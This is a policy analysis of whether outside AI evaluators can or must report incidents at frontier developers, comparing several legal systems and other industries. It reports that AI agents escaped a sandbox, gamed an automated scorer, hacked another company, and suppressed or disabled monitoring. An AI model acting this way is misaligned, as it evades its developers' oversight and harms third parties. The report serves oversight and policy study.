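When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced this policy in September, he said evaluators would verify safety practices, "report incidents" and help assess how models are trained. That is an unusually direct endorsement of using evaluators to report incidents, but he did not specify in that passage who would receive the reports. If evaluators reported only to Anthropic's management, they would add a useful internal check, but no outside authority would hear from them.

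#### Verdicts without evidence

Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly whether the claims hold up, as auditors do in other industries. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute cleanly, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. She therefore thinks the evidence itself should be public.

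If Cotra is right, redaction does more harm in AI than in accounting. A financial auditor's opinion can be a page long and still be useful, because the rules for reaching it are public and other accountants apply the same ones. AI evaluators have no such rules, so when a company removes the evidence, the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement, and other researchers cannot use the case to develop better rules. Cotra's employer published the heavily redacted report on Anthropic six weeks after her essay.

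### Free credits, donors and friends

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it also uses their free credits for its general research. A company unhappy with a report could therefore disrupt unrelated work by withdrawing the credits. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it cannot remove.

The free credits are now less of a problem than they might seem. METR's *Updates* reports that the organisation raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The $400,000 of free credits it used on the Hugging Face investigation is less than 1% of that, so METR could have paid for them itself. Bot Mutiny reports that in the November assessment, too, METR used Anthropic's free credits mostly to analyse data. METR could replace much of this free access with paid access to public models, but it could not buy access to internal models or company records,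 or interviews with researchers.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that accounting rules, if they applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

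METR has nevertheless criticised the companies in public. In May it said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but suggested that describing the speed-up as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

These examples do not fully answer Gyges. In both cases METR was reviewing a document that Anthropic had already decided to publish, and Anthropic had invited the criticism. Revealing something that a company badly wanted to hide would be a harder test. METR would probably feel pressure to hold back, since it admitted that not wanting to deter developers had influenced its report on the Hugging Face attack.

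METR also has a conflict of interest outside the companies. The UK's AISI is one of its donors, and after AISI's own incident in July, the institute brought in METR to carry out the independent review. A grant from a testing institute is less worrying than one from a developer, but METR was still assessing one of its funders.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers share more when they can control what becomes public. OpenAI gave METR over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and Anthropic showed it data that would interest competitors. If the companies had not been able to redact what METR published, they would probably have shared summaries instead. The public might then have learned less, even if METR had published everything it received.

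Anthropic's particular argument also has some force. Many people who want outside evaluation worry that AI is advancing too quickly for society to manage. If METR published a detailed account of what made Anthropic's research faster, other companies would use it to speed up theirs. But the same argument would protect almost any valuable secret, and outsiders cannot tell which redacted passages would have helped a competitor.

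Evaluators are also targets for thieves. An organisation that works with several frontier developers may hold confidential information from all of them, and it has far less money for security than they do. METR disclosed on 31 August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case.

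These attacks are a good reason for METR's codenames and restricted transcripts. If an intruder takes over one researcher's account, keeping projects separate limits the loss to the ones that researcher works on.

METR also showed that an organisation can disclose an incident without exposing its secrets. It told the public what the attackers had taken, what it believed they had not reached and how it had responded. Developers could let evaluators publish similarly brief accounts of incidents at the developers' companies. The contract terms METR has described do not include this permission, so a developer could treat even the fact that an incident occurred as non-public information and remove it.

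## Whether the law lets or makes an evaluator report an incident

A law can override a confidentiality clause in a contract. An evaluator who learns of an incident needs to know whether the law requires or permits a report, whether it protects an evaluator who makes one, and which authority would receive it. The answers differ between California, New York, the US federal government, the European Union and Britain, but none of these jurisdictions requires an outside evaluator to report, because the duties fall on developers.

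Protection is the hardest of these questions, because whistleblower laws mostly stop employers from punishing their own staff. If a METR researcher reported a theft at OpenAI, METR would be unlikely to fire the researcher. OpenAI would be more likely to sue METR for breach of contract or not invite it back.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

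Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

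A "catastrophic" risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. These thresholds are so high that a company would not have to report it if a thief copied its most advanced model and nobody was hurt.

Members of the public may also report critical safety incidents, and nothing in the law suggests that evaluators are excluded. But the person reporting has to explain why the event meets the definition, so this route does not suit a worrying event that falls short of it. The office must review developers' reports but "may" review the public's. The law exempts both kinds from public records requests, so the office can keep them confidential, and filing a report would not make a developer's secrets public. The law does not say whether an evaluator can file a report if its contract forbids it.

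The whistleblower section overrides contracts, but only for a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and may not make a contract that prevents such reports.

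The definition does not specify whose employee the person must be. A METR researcher who assesses risks at Anthropic could argue that it covers them. A court would probably disagree, because the rest of the section deals with a developer's own workforce, including workplace notices and an anonymous internal complaint process. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, expressly counted contractors and unpaid advisers as employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible for protection.

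An evaluator can bring a critical safety incident to the state's attention without breaking its contract by telling the developer about it in writing. The developer can then hardly deny having discovered the incident, and its 15 days to report begin. Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Read literally, that includes one by an outsider such as METR. In both cases, the developer writes the account that the state receives.

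The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If one of CAISI's testing agreements is such a contract and requires the developer to keep something secret, the developer might not have to report it to California.

Starting in 2030, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under the final law, a large developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved with each new model.

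### Why the Hugging Face attack appeared to fall outside the law

In July 2026, news came out that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

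This is too simple, because one of the four categories, a model's deception of its developer, can apply without any injury. The exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI's benchmark was designed to measure hacking. The other three categories don't apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

OpenAI could still reasonably have argued that the attack did not qualify. The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer and get into Hugging Face. An evaluator who wanted to report the attack would have had to establish two debatable points: that the agents' behavior amounted to deceiving OpenAI in order to escape its controls, and that it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

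A later discovery looks closer to the definition. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents used deception and were doing ordinary work at the time, the exclusion for tests would not apply. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are confidential.

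Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, he considered it a mistake that California had ended up with a narrower law that did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In August, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself had asked the state to strengthen the law.

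### New York

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same gaps (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

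Under the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough facts to form "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, even if it has not finished investigating. A written warning from an evaluator could supply those facts. The penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

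As in California, members of the public may report incidents, and the office may choose whether to review their reports. But New York's final law has no whistleblower section of its own. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that lawmakers dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits that earlier drafts had included.

New York's general labour law protects workers who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer broke no law. It also covers individuals who work as independent contractors, so it would help a freelance tester hired directly by a developer. It would probably not help an employee of METR or Apollo, because it covers reports about the worker's own employer.

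The New York State Legislature's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the new office consider further reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. The section does not limit these requirements to developers, although an evaluator could challenge a rule that went beyond the rest of the act. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that deals with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

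### Telling a US official a trade secret

No general federal law requires an evaluator to report an AI incident. Staying silent about someone else's crime is not normally an offence unless the person actively conceals it. But a federal law protects some people who choose to speak.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret under these conditions:

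1. They disclose it in confidence.
2. They disclose it to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer.
3. Their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity also covers people who aren't employees, so a METR researcher could use it. The researcher would only need to suspect a violation, and the suspect could be someone other than the developer. If a thief had copied a model's weights, or an employee had used an internal model to hack a rival, the researcher could describe the crime to the FBI and include any secrets needed to explain it.

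The immunity is much less useful when an incident broke no law. Suppose an internal model copies itself to an unmonitored server belonging to its developer. The company has not hacked anyone, and no statute governs which of the company's own machines a model may run on. An evaluator who took the details to an official would not be reporting a suspected violation, so the immunity would not apply, however dangerous the event. The same is true if a model deceives its trainers or if filters stop working for a month.

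SB 53 reduces this problem somewhat. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company had promised to monitor all internal use of its models, an unmonitored copy would suggest that the company had broken its promise and therefore the law. The evaluator would have a suspected violation to report even though the escape itself was legal. How much this helps depends on how specific the company's promises are.

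Another weakness of the immunity is that it covers trade secret law but does not mention breach of contract. The bare fact that a model escaped may not be a trade secret, since a competitor could not build anything with it, but the evaluator's NDA could still cover it.

American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement that would conceal wrongdoing. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), the owners of an oil well hired a surveying firm, which promised to keep the results secret. The survey indicated that the well ran under a neighbour's land, and the firm told the neighbour. A federal appeals court refused to award the owners damages for the broken promise. An evaluator who found evidence of a crime would be in a similar position, but the case would be much less help to one who found a dangerous event that was legal. California also protects people from many kinds of lawsuit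 when they report suspected wrongdoing to officials, but its courts apply that protection less consistently to broken contracts.

Securities law is clearer about contracts. Under a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, nobody may use a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual, whether or not they work for the company, from telling the commission's staff about a possible violation of securities law. This could matter for Anthropic, which has described its AI risks to investors in its filing for a stock market listing. If an evaluator knew of an incident that made those statements misleading, it could report this to the SEC whatever its contract said. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, and it has no particular expertise in containing an escaped model.

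CAISI's staff have separate protection as federal employees. Federal whistleblower law covers disclosures about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. It does not protect employees who publish classified information or information that a statute specifically forbids them to release. Employees can take such information to their department's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints from federal whistleblowers. A disclosure about a private company is harder to fit into this law than one about the agency itself, because Congress wrote the law mainly to expose failings in government.

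### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The category covers the most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign, sets deadlines for the first report:

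| Kind of incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code therefore treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, while California and New York do not. As in those states, the developer has the duty to report. But signatories also promise to tell outsiders about any direct channel for reporting incidents to the AI Office.

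Signatories to the code also agree not to retaliate legally or technically against some outside evaluators for testing a model already on the market or publishing their findings. The evaluators must follow rules, such as not misusing customers' data. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms are much better than an NDA that lets the developer remove any non-public fact, but they concern findings from testing a released model and would not obviously cover an evaluator who saw evidence of a theft in the developer's internal records.

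EU whistleblower law is also unusually broad. It protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including the self-employed and staff of a company's contractors and suppliers. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It can protect the organisation a whistleblower works for as well, and it counts early cancellation of a service contract as retaliation. A contract cannot take these rights away. Workers may report to national authorities or to the AI Office, which opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025. Except in emergencies, they can generally go public only after an authority has failed to act.

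The whistleblower must reasonably believe that the information reveals a breach of EU law. This is easier to show in the EU than in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers to secure their most capable models and reduce systemic risks. The theft of a model's weights would itself suggest that the security was inadequate.

European law has two serious limits here. Its obligations mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and may not cover a model that it uses only for its own research, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Also, METR is based in California and Apollo in London, both outside the EU, and a court might not apply EU whistleblower law to an American contract about work done in San Francisco.

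The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refused access could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts would have to protect trade secrets, but they could tell the Commission everything they found.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt such an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel does not need evidence that anyone broke the law. Its members must be independent of AI developers, which could exclude staff of evaluators that developers pay. An evaluator's staff might still pass a concern to the panel, but they would depend on whistleblower law for protection.

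### Britain

British law does not require AISI, Apollo or any other evaluator to report an AI incident, and Britain has no frontier AI regulator to receive a report. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that they are disclosing wrongdoing or danger and that doing so is in the public interest. Danger to anyone's health or safety is enough, even if it breaks no law and has not yet caused harm.

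A worker can report the danger to their employer or, if another organisation is responsible for it, to that organisation. An Apollo researcher who told OpenAI about a danger at OpenAI would therefore be protected. Workers can also go to an official body on a government list, if the matter falls within that body's responsibilities. The list includes health and safety regulators and data protection regulators, but an escaped AI model might not be any listed body's responsibility. The conditions for telling a journalist are stricter.

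All of this protects the researcher against Apollo. The act cancels any agreement between a worker and their employer that would prevent a protected disclosure, but not Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI sued Apollo in an English court, Apollo would have to argue that the public interest justified breaking the confidence.

English courts have accepted that argument even when the company had done nothing wrong. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1985), two former employees of a firm that made breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents casting doubt on the accuracy of the machines, which the police were using to convict drivers. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because the public had a strong interest in knowing about the possible errors. An evaluator with proof that a developer's safeguards did not work could make a similar case, but would learn whether it succeeded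 only after being sued. The contract might also say that American law applies.

AISI's staff are civil servants and have the same whistleblower protection as other workers, unless ministers certify that national security requires otherwise. The protection doesn't cover a disclosure that is itself a crime. Staff whose work involves GCHQ or allied governments risk committing one, because the Official Secrets Act 1989 contains no public interest defence.

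### When an authority asks first

An evaluator is in a much stronger legal position if an authority orders it to speak, because a private confidentiality agreement does not override a valid subpoena (a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence). Most NDAs allow disclosures that the law requires, though the evaluator usually has to notify the company first. The company can then ask a court to narrow the demand or keep the material out of public view.

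California's case against OpenAI shows how much an authority can get this way. In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, he served a subpoena about incidents arising from OpenAI's operations and models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

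California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR, which could not compel disclosure as California could, learned of only two unpublished cases from the four companies it assessed that spring. The comparison is rough because the counts cover different periods and may use different definitions.

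No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for a difficulty every major developer had identified. A subpoena does not guarantee full cooperation either. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

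The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office invokes the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws are much broader than SB 53, so Bonta did not need the attack to qualify as a critical safety incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". If the court accepts this approach, an evaluator might have grounds to suspect a violation of law even when an incident falls below SB 53's thresholds. That would make the federal trade secret immunity more useful.

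The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also sought information directly from developers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that news of the FTC's widening inquiry came a day before Bonta announced his subpoena. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

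These authorities approached the developers, which hold the fullest records, but they could also subpoena an evaluator. An investigator could, for example, check OpenAI's answers against METR's private report on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not write. An evaluator can hand over only the documents it kept, though its staff could still testify about what they saw. Apollo would be harder to reach, because an American authority would normally need help from a British court to compel a witness in London.

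A subpoena could even suit an evaluator, because the developer could not fairly accuse it of choosing to break its promise. But an authority has to know there is something to ask about. California began investigating after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made the attack public. If an incident has stayed inside the company, an authority is unlikely to send a subpoena until someone hints at it, and hinting may itself breach the evaluator's contract.

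### Duties and protections compared

The table covers outside evaluators, including government testers where it mentions them.

| Jurisdiction | Must the evaluator report? | May it report? | Is it protected? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No; the developer must, within 15 days | Yes, as a member of the public, if the event is a critical safety incident | Probably not under SB 53, whose protection is for certain employees | Office of Emergency Services |
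| New York, from January 2027 | No; the developer must, within 72 hours | Yes, on the same terms as in California | Not under the RAISE Act; general labour law may cover a freelancer hired by the developer | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US federal law | No | Yes, most safely in confidence and about a suspected violation of law | Individuals have immunity under trade secret law, but a contract claim may remain; CAISI staff have federal whistleblower protection | Any suitable government official; for CAISI staff, the inspector general or Office of Special Counsel |
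| European Union | No; the developer must, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Yes, about a suspected breach of EU law | Yes, including contractors' staff and their organisations, but perhaps not for work done outside the EU | AI Office or a national authority |
| Britain | No | Yes, if a court would accept that the public interest justified it | Workers are protected against their own employer; the evaluator has only a defence in court | The employer, the developer or a listed regulator, none of them specific to frontier AI |

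## What a duty to report would gain and cost

All existing duties to report AI incidents fall on developers. Other industries have long relied on outsiders as well. An American auditor must sometimes bypass a client and report to the regulator, government inspectors keep offices inside nuclear plants, and air crash investigators can demand an airline's records. The law guarantees these outsiders access, while METR and AISI have no such guarantee.

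### Company auditors

Auditors are in a similar position to contracted evaluators. The company chooses them, shows them its confidential records and can replace them. In 1995 Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act, which sets out what auditors must do if they come across a possible illegal act. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lays down these steps:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred. It can be a breach of any law, whether or not it affects the accounts.
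2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor reports to the board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management has not dealt with it properly, and this failure would justify resigning or departing from the standard audit opinion.
4. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
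5. If the copy does not arrive, the auditor has one business day to send its own report to the SEC. The auditor may resign at this point, but must still send the report.

Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what it says in that report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send it. An AI evaluator has no such protection from lawsuits and faces no such fine. The last step also prevents the auditor from leaving silently, as METR's spring pilot allowed an evaluator to do.

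Auditors have access because a company listed on an American stock exchange must have its accounts audited. It can dismiss an auditor who asks awkward questions, but it must then announce the change and find another. The law also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the lead partner on each audit to step aside after five years.

There is little evidence that section 10A works. *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000), by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had received only six reports by December 1999, nearly four years after the duty took effect. The SEC had identified seven more cases in which an auditor might have owed a report. It was pursuing three and had decided that the other four did not involve the kind of illegal act that triggers the duty. GAO's follow-up, *Securities Exchange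 Act* (2003), put the total number of reports at 29.

That is very few for a market with thousands of listed companies, in years that included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The number may be low because the threat of a report makes companies fix problems or confess before the last step, or because auditors avoid reaching the conclusions that would oblige them to report. The count alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but each condition in the law gives an auditor who wants to keep a client another reason to decide that no report is due.

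The trigger would also work poorly for AI, because some of the most worrying incidents break no law. An AI version would have to list the events an evaluator must report.

### Inspectors with an office at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. These resident inspectors are federal employees who walk around the plant, sit in on meetings and read the operator's records.

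NRC regulations require a plant's operator to give inspectors free office space. The operator must also give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of a regular employee, and must not let staff warn one another that an inspector is on the way. An operator that refused would risk its licence. This is close to what the leaders of AI companies promised embedded evaluators in September, except that a plant operator cannot narrow the terms later.

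Resident inspectors already work for the regulator, so they do not need a special trigger to report. The operator must also notify the NRC of serious events, in some cases within an hour, and the inspectors can check its account against what they have seen. No AI evaluator checks a company's account in this way for a state regulator.

An instructive failure of the system was discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant had resident inspectors throughout the years the damage developed. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have caught the problem, and that inspectors who knew about the acid deposits had not recognised how serious they were.

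The inspectors had access and the right to report, but the hole still grew. An AI evaluator would be more likely to make this kind of mistake, because engineers understand corrosion far better than anyone understands the early signs of a model escaping control. The programme's successes are harder to count than its failures, because no accident happens when an operator repairs a fault after an inspector asks about it.

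### Crash investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) begins its work after an accident has happened. An airline must notify it of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. Investigators can enter the site, inspect documents and subpoena witnesses. The board must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but PolicyRisk notes that the board cannot write regulations, impose fines or force anyone to follow its recommendations.

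This lack of power probably helps the board get cooperation. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts, who work under the board's direction, and people suing for damages cannot use the board's report as evidence in court. The companies must accept that the findings will be public.

The NTSB has long reported that recipients act on about four in five of its recommendations. Flying has also become much safer, although better aircraft, training and regulation all contributed. The evidence for the NTSB is stronger than for section 10A because anyone can read its reports and follow what regulators and manufacturers changed as a result.

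Aviation has a separate system for near misses. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but no warning had reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them. NASA has run the programme since 1976 and removes names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

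The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, describes the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022. The board produced a useful investigation of an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, although it had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo, partway through an investigation of a major telecoms breach. Congress had never written the board into law, and it has not yet done so for CAISI.

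### Proposals for AI

METR published its own proposal on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. As The Decoder describes it, companies would systematically log cases where agents acted against their users' or developers' intentions. Independent researchers would lead investigations of the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth.

The researchers would be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, they might have the developer remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The following month, METR spent six days at OpenAI without access to the main model, which was closer to the narrower kind of investigation.

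METR's proposal would improve an investigation once someone had noticed an incident and the company had agreed to let outsiders in, but it would not require evaluators to report anything to an authority.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, wants the government to do the investigating. In a September *Guardian* article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length, the institute's Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena wrote that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate what had happened at OpenAI. They proposed a federal body modelled on the NTSB that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

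Their plan includes some protections for developers. Investigations would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident in question, the law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face several inquiries at once. At an event the institute co-hosted in August, Arnold also called for mandatory incident reporting, arguing that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" (LawAI (2026)). The two ideas depend on each other, since an investigator with subpoena power still has to learn that an incident has happened, and an evaluator inside the company could report it.

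A third possibility is a confidential report to a testing institute. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed something close to this, a national hub for AI incident reports, probably at NIST, which also houses CAISI. Reporting would be voluntary and would cover accidents, security breaches and other hazardous events.

Such a hub could hold evidence that public databases lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published by GovAI, notes that existing incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. A testing institute has staff who can interpret that material and some practice in keeping it secret. But an institute that cannot fine a developer, and whose superiors may not let it publish, might do very little with an alarming report.

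#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan is a bill in Congress that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The Canary Institute estimates that about five companies meet these thresholds.

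The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to give its verifier prompt access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would send an assessment to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If the verifier later decided that a favourable assessment no longer held, it would have seven days to send another report. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model, including its use inside the company.

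This would make a private evaluator a reporting channel by law, but the triggers don't fit incidents well. If somebody stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The verifier would have to report only if it concluded that the theft undermined its last assessment or created an imminent danger. A good verifier would probably reach that conclusion, but section 10A shows what can happen when a duty depends on the judgement of somebody the company pays.

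The bill shields verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, so victims could not easily sue them. But it does not specifically protect a verifier's report the way Section 10A protects an auditor's report. A developer could hardly enforce a contract against a report that the FRONTIER Act required, but it might still try to sue over one that the act only permitted, such as a referral of a lesser violation to the attorney general. The Canary Institute's analysis also criticizes the bill for dropping the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft.

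The bill would give the government limited power to investigate, although according to the same analysis it gives none. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after an incident at one of the largest developers, and could ask for the verifier's supporting material. It would have no comparable power over smaller developers.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would override the incident-reporting parts of California's and New York's laws. Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran, has drafted a simpler bill that would give developers seven days to notify the Commerce Department of serious incidents (Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*),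 but it puts no duty on evaluators.

The table compares these plans with the rule for auditors.

| Plan | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A, for auditors | A material illegal act that management has not dealt with | The board, then the SEC | One business day for the company, then one for the auditor | No private lawsuit over the report |
| METR's investigations | The most serious cases of agents misbehaving | The public and other interested parties, through the findings | None; a full inquiry takes weeks or months | Whatever the company agrees to |
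| Federal investigator | "Clear triggers", not yet defined | The investigator | Not yet defined | Legal protection for some confidential information |
| Hub at NIST | Anything that someone chooses to report | Probably NIST | None | Would depend on the law that created the hub |
| FRONTIER Act, for verifiers | A favourable assessment that no longer holds, or an imminent catastrophe | Commerce Department | Seven days, or 72 hours for a catastrophe | Immunity from most claims over a catastrophe |

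None of the AI plans has everything an evaluator would need to report incidents reliably. The simplest improvement would be to combine the FRONTIER Act's access and deadlines with section 10A's protection, and to add a short list of events that the evaluator must report even if it thinks they are unimportant, such as theft of weights, an agent running outside its developer's control, or the disabling of monitoring. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents more broadly, including events that could have caused harm. That would catch more near misses, but if every test in which an agent cheated counted, the recipient would get more reports than it could handle.

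### Would companies show evaluators less?

If evaluators who depend on a developer's consent for access had to report incidents, the developer's lawyers might advise showing them less, and the public could end up with fewer reports.

METR has acknowledged a milder form of this worry, which affected how it drafted and edited its Hugging Face report. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued more bluntly that METR's access to future incidents was "entirely dependent on OpenAI's goodwill". A duty to report would oblige METR to disclose things that OpenAI wanted to keep private.

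A developer could restrict what evaluators see without removing them. It could answer questions with summaries instead of transcripts, keep security logs outside the agreed scope, or discuss awkward events in meetings without the evaluator. Outsiders would find these changes hard to notice, and each would have a plausible explanation. A small developer that had never admitted an evaluator could carry on without one.

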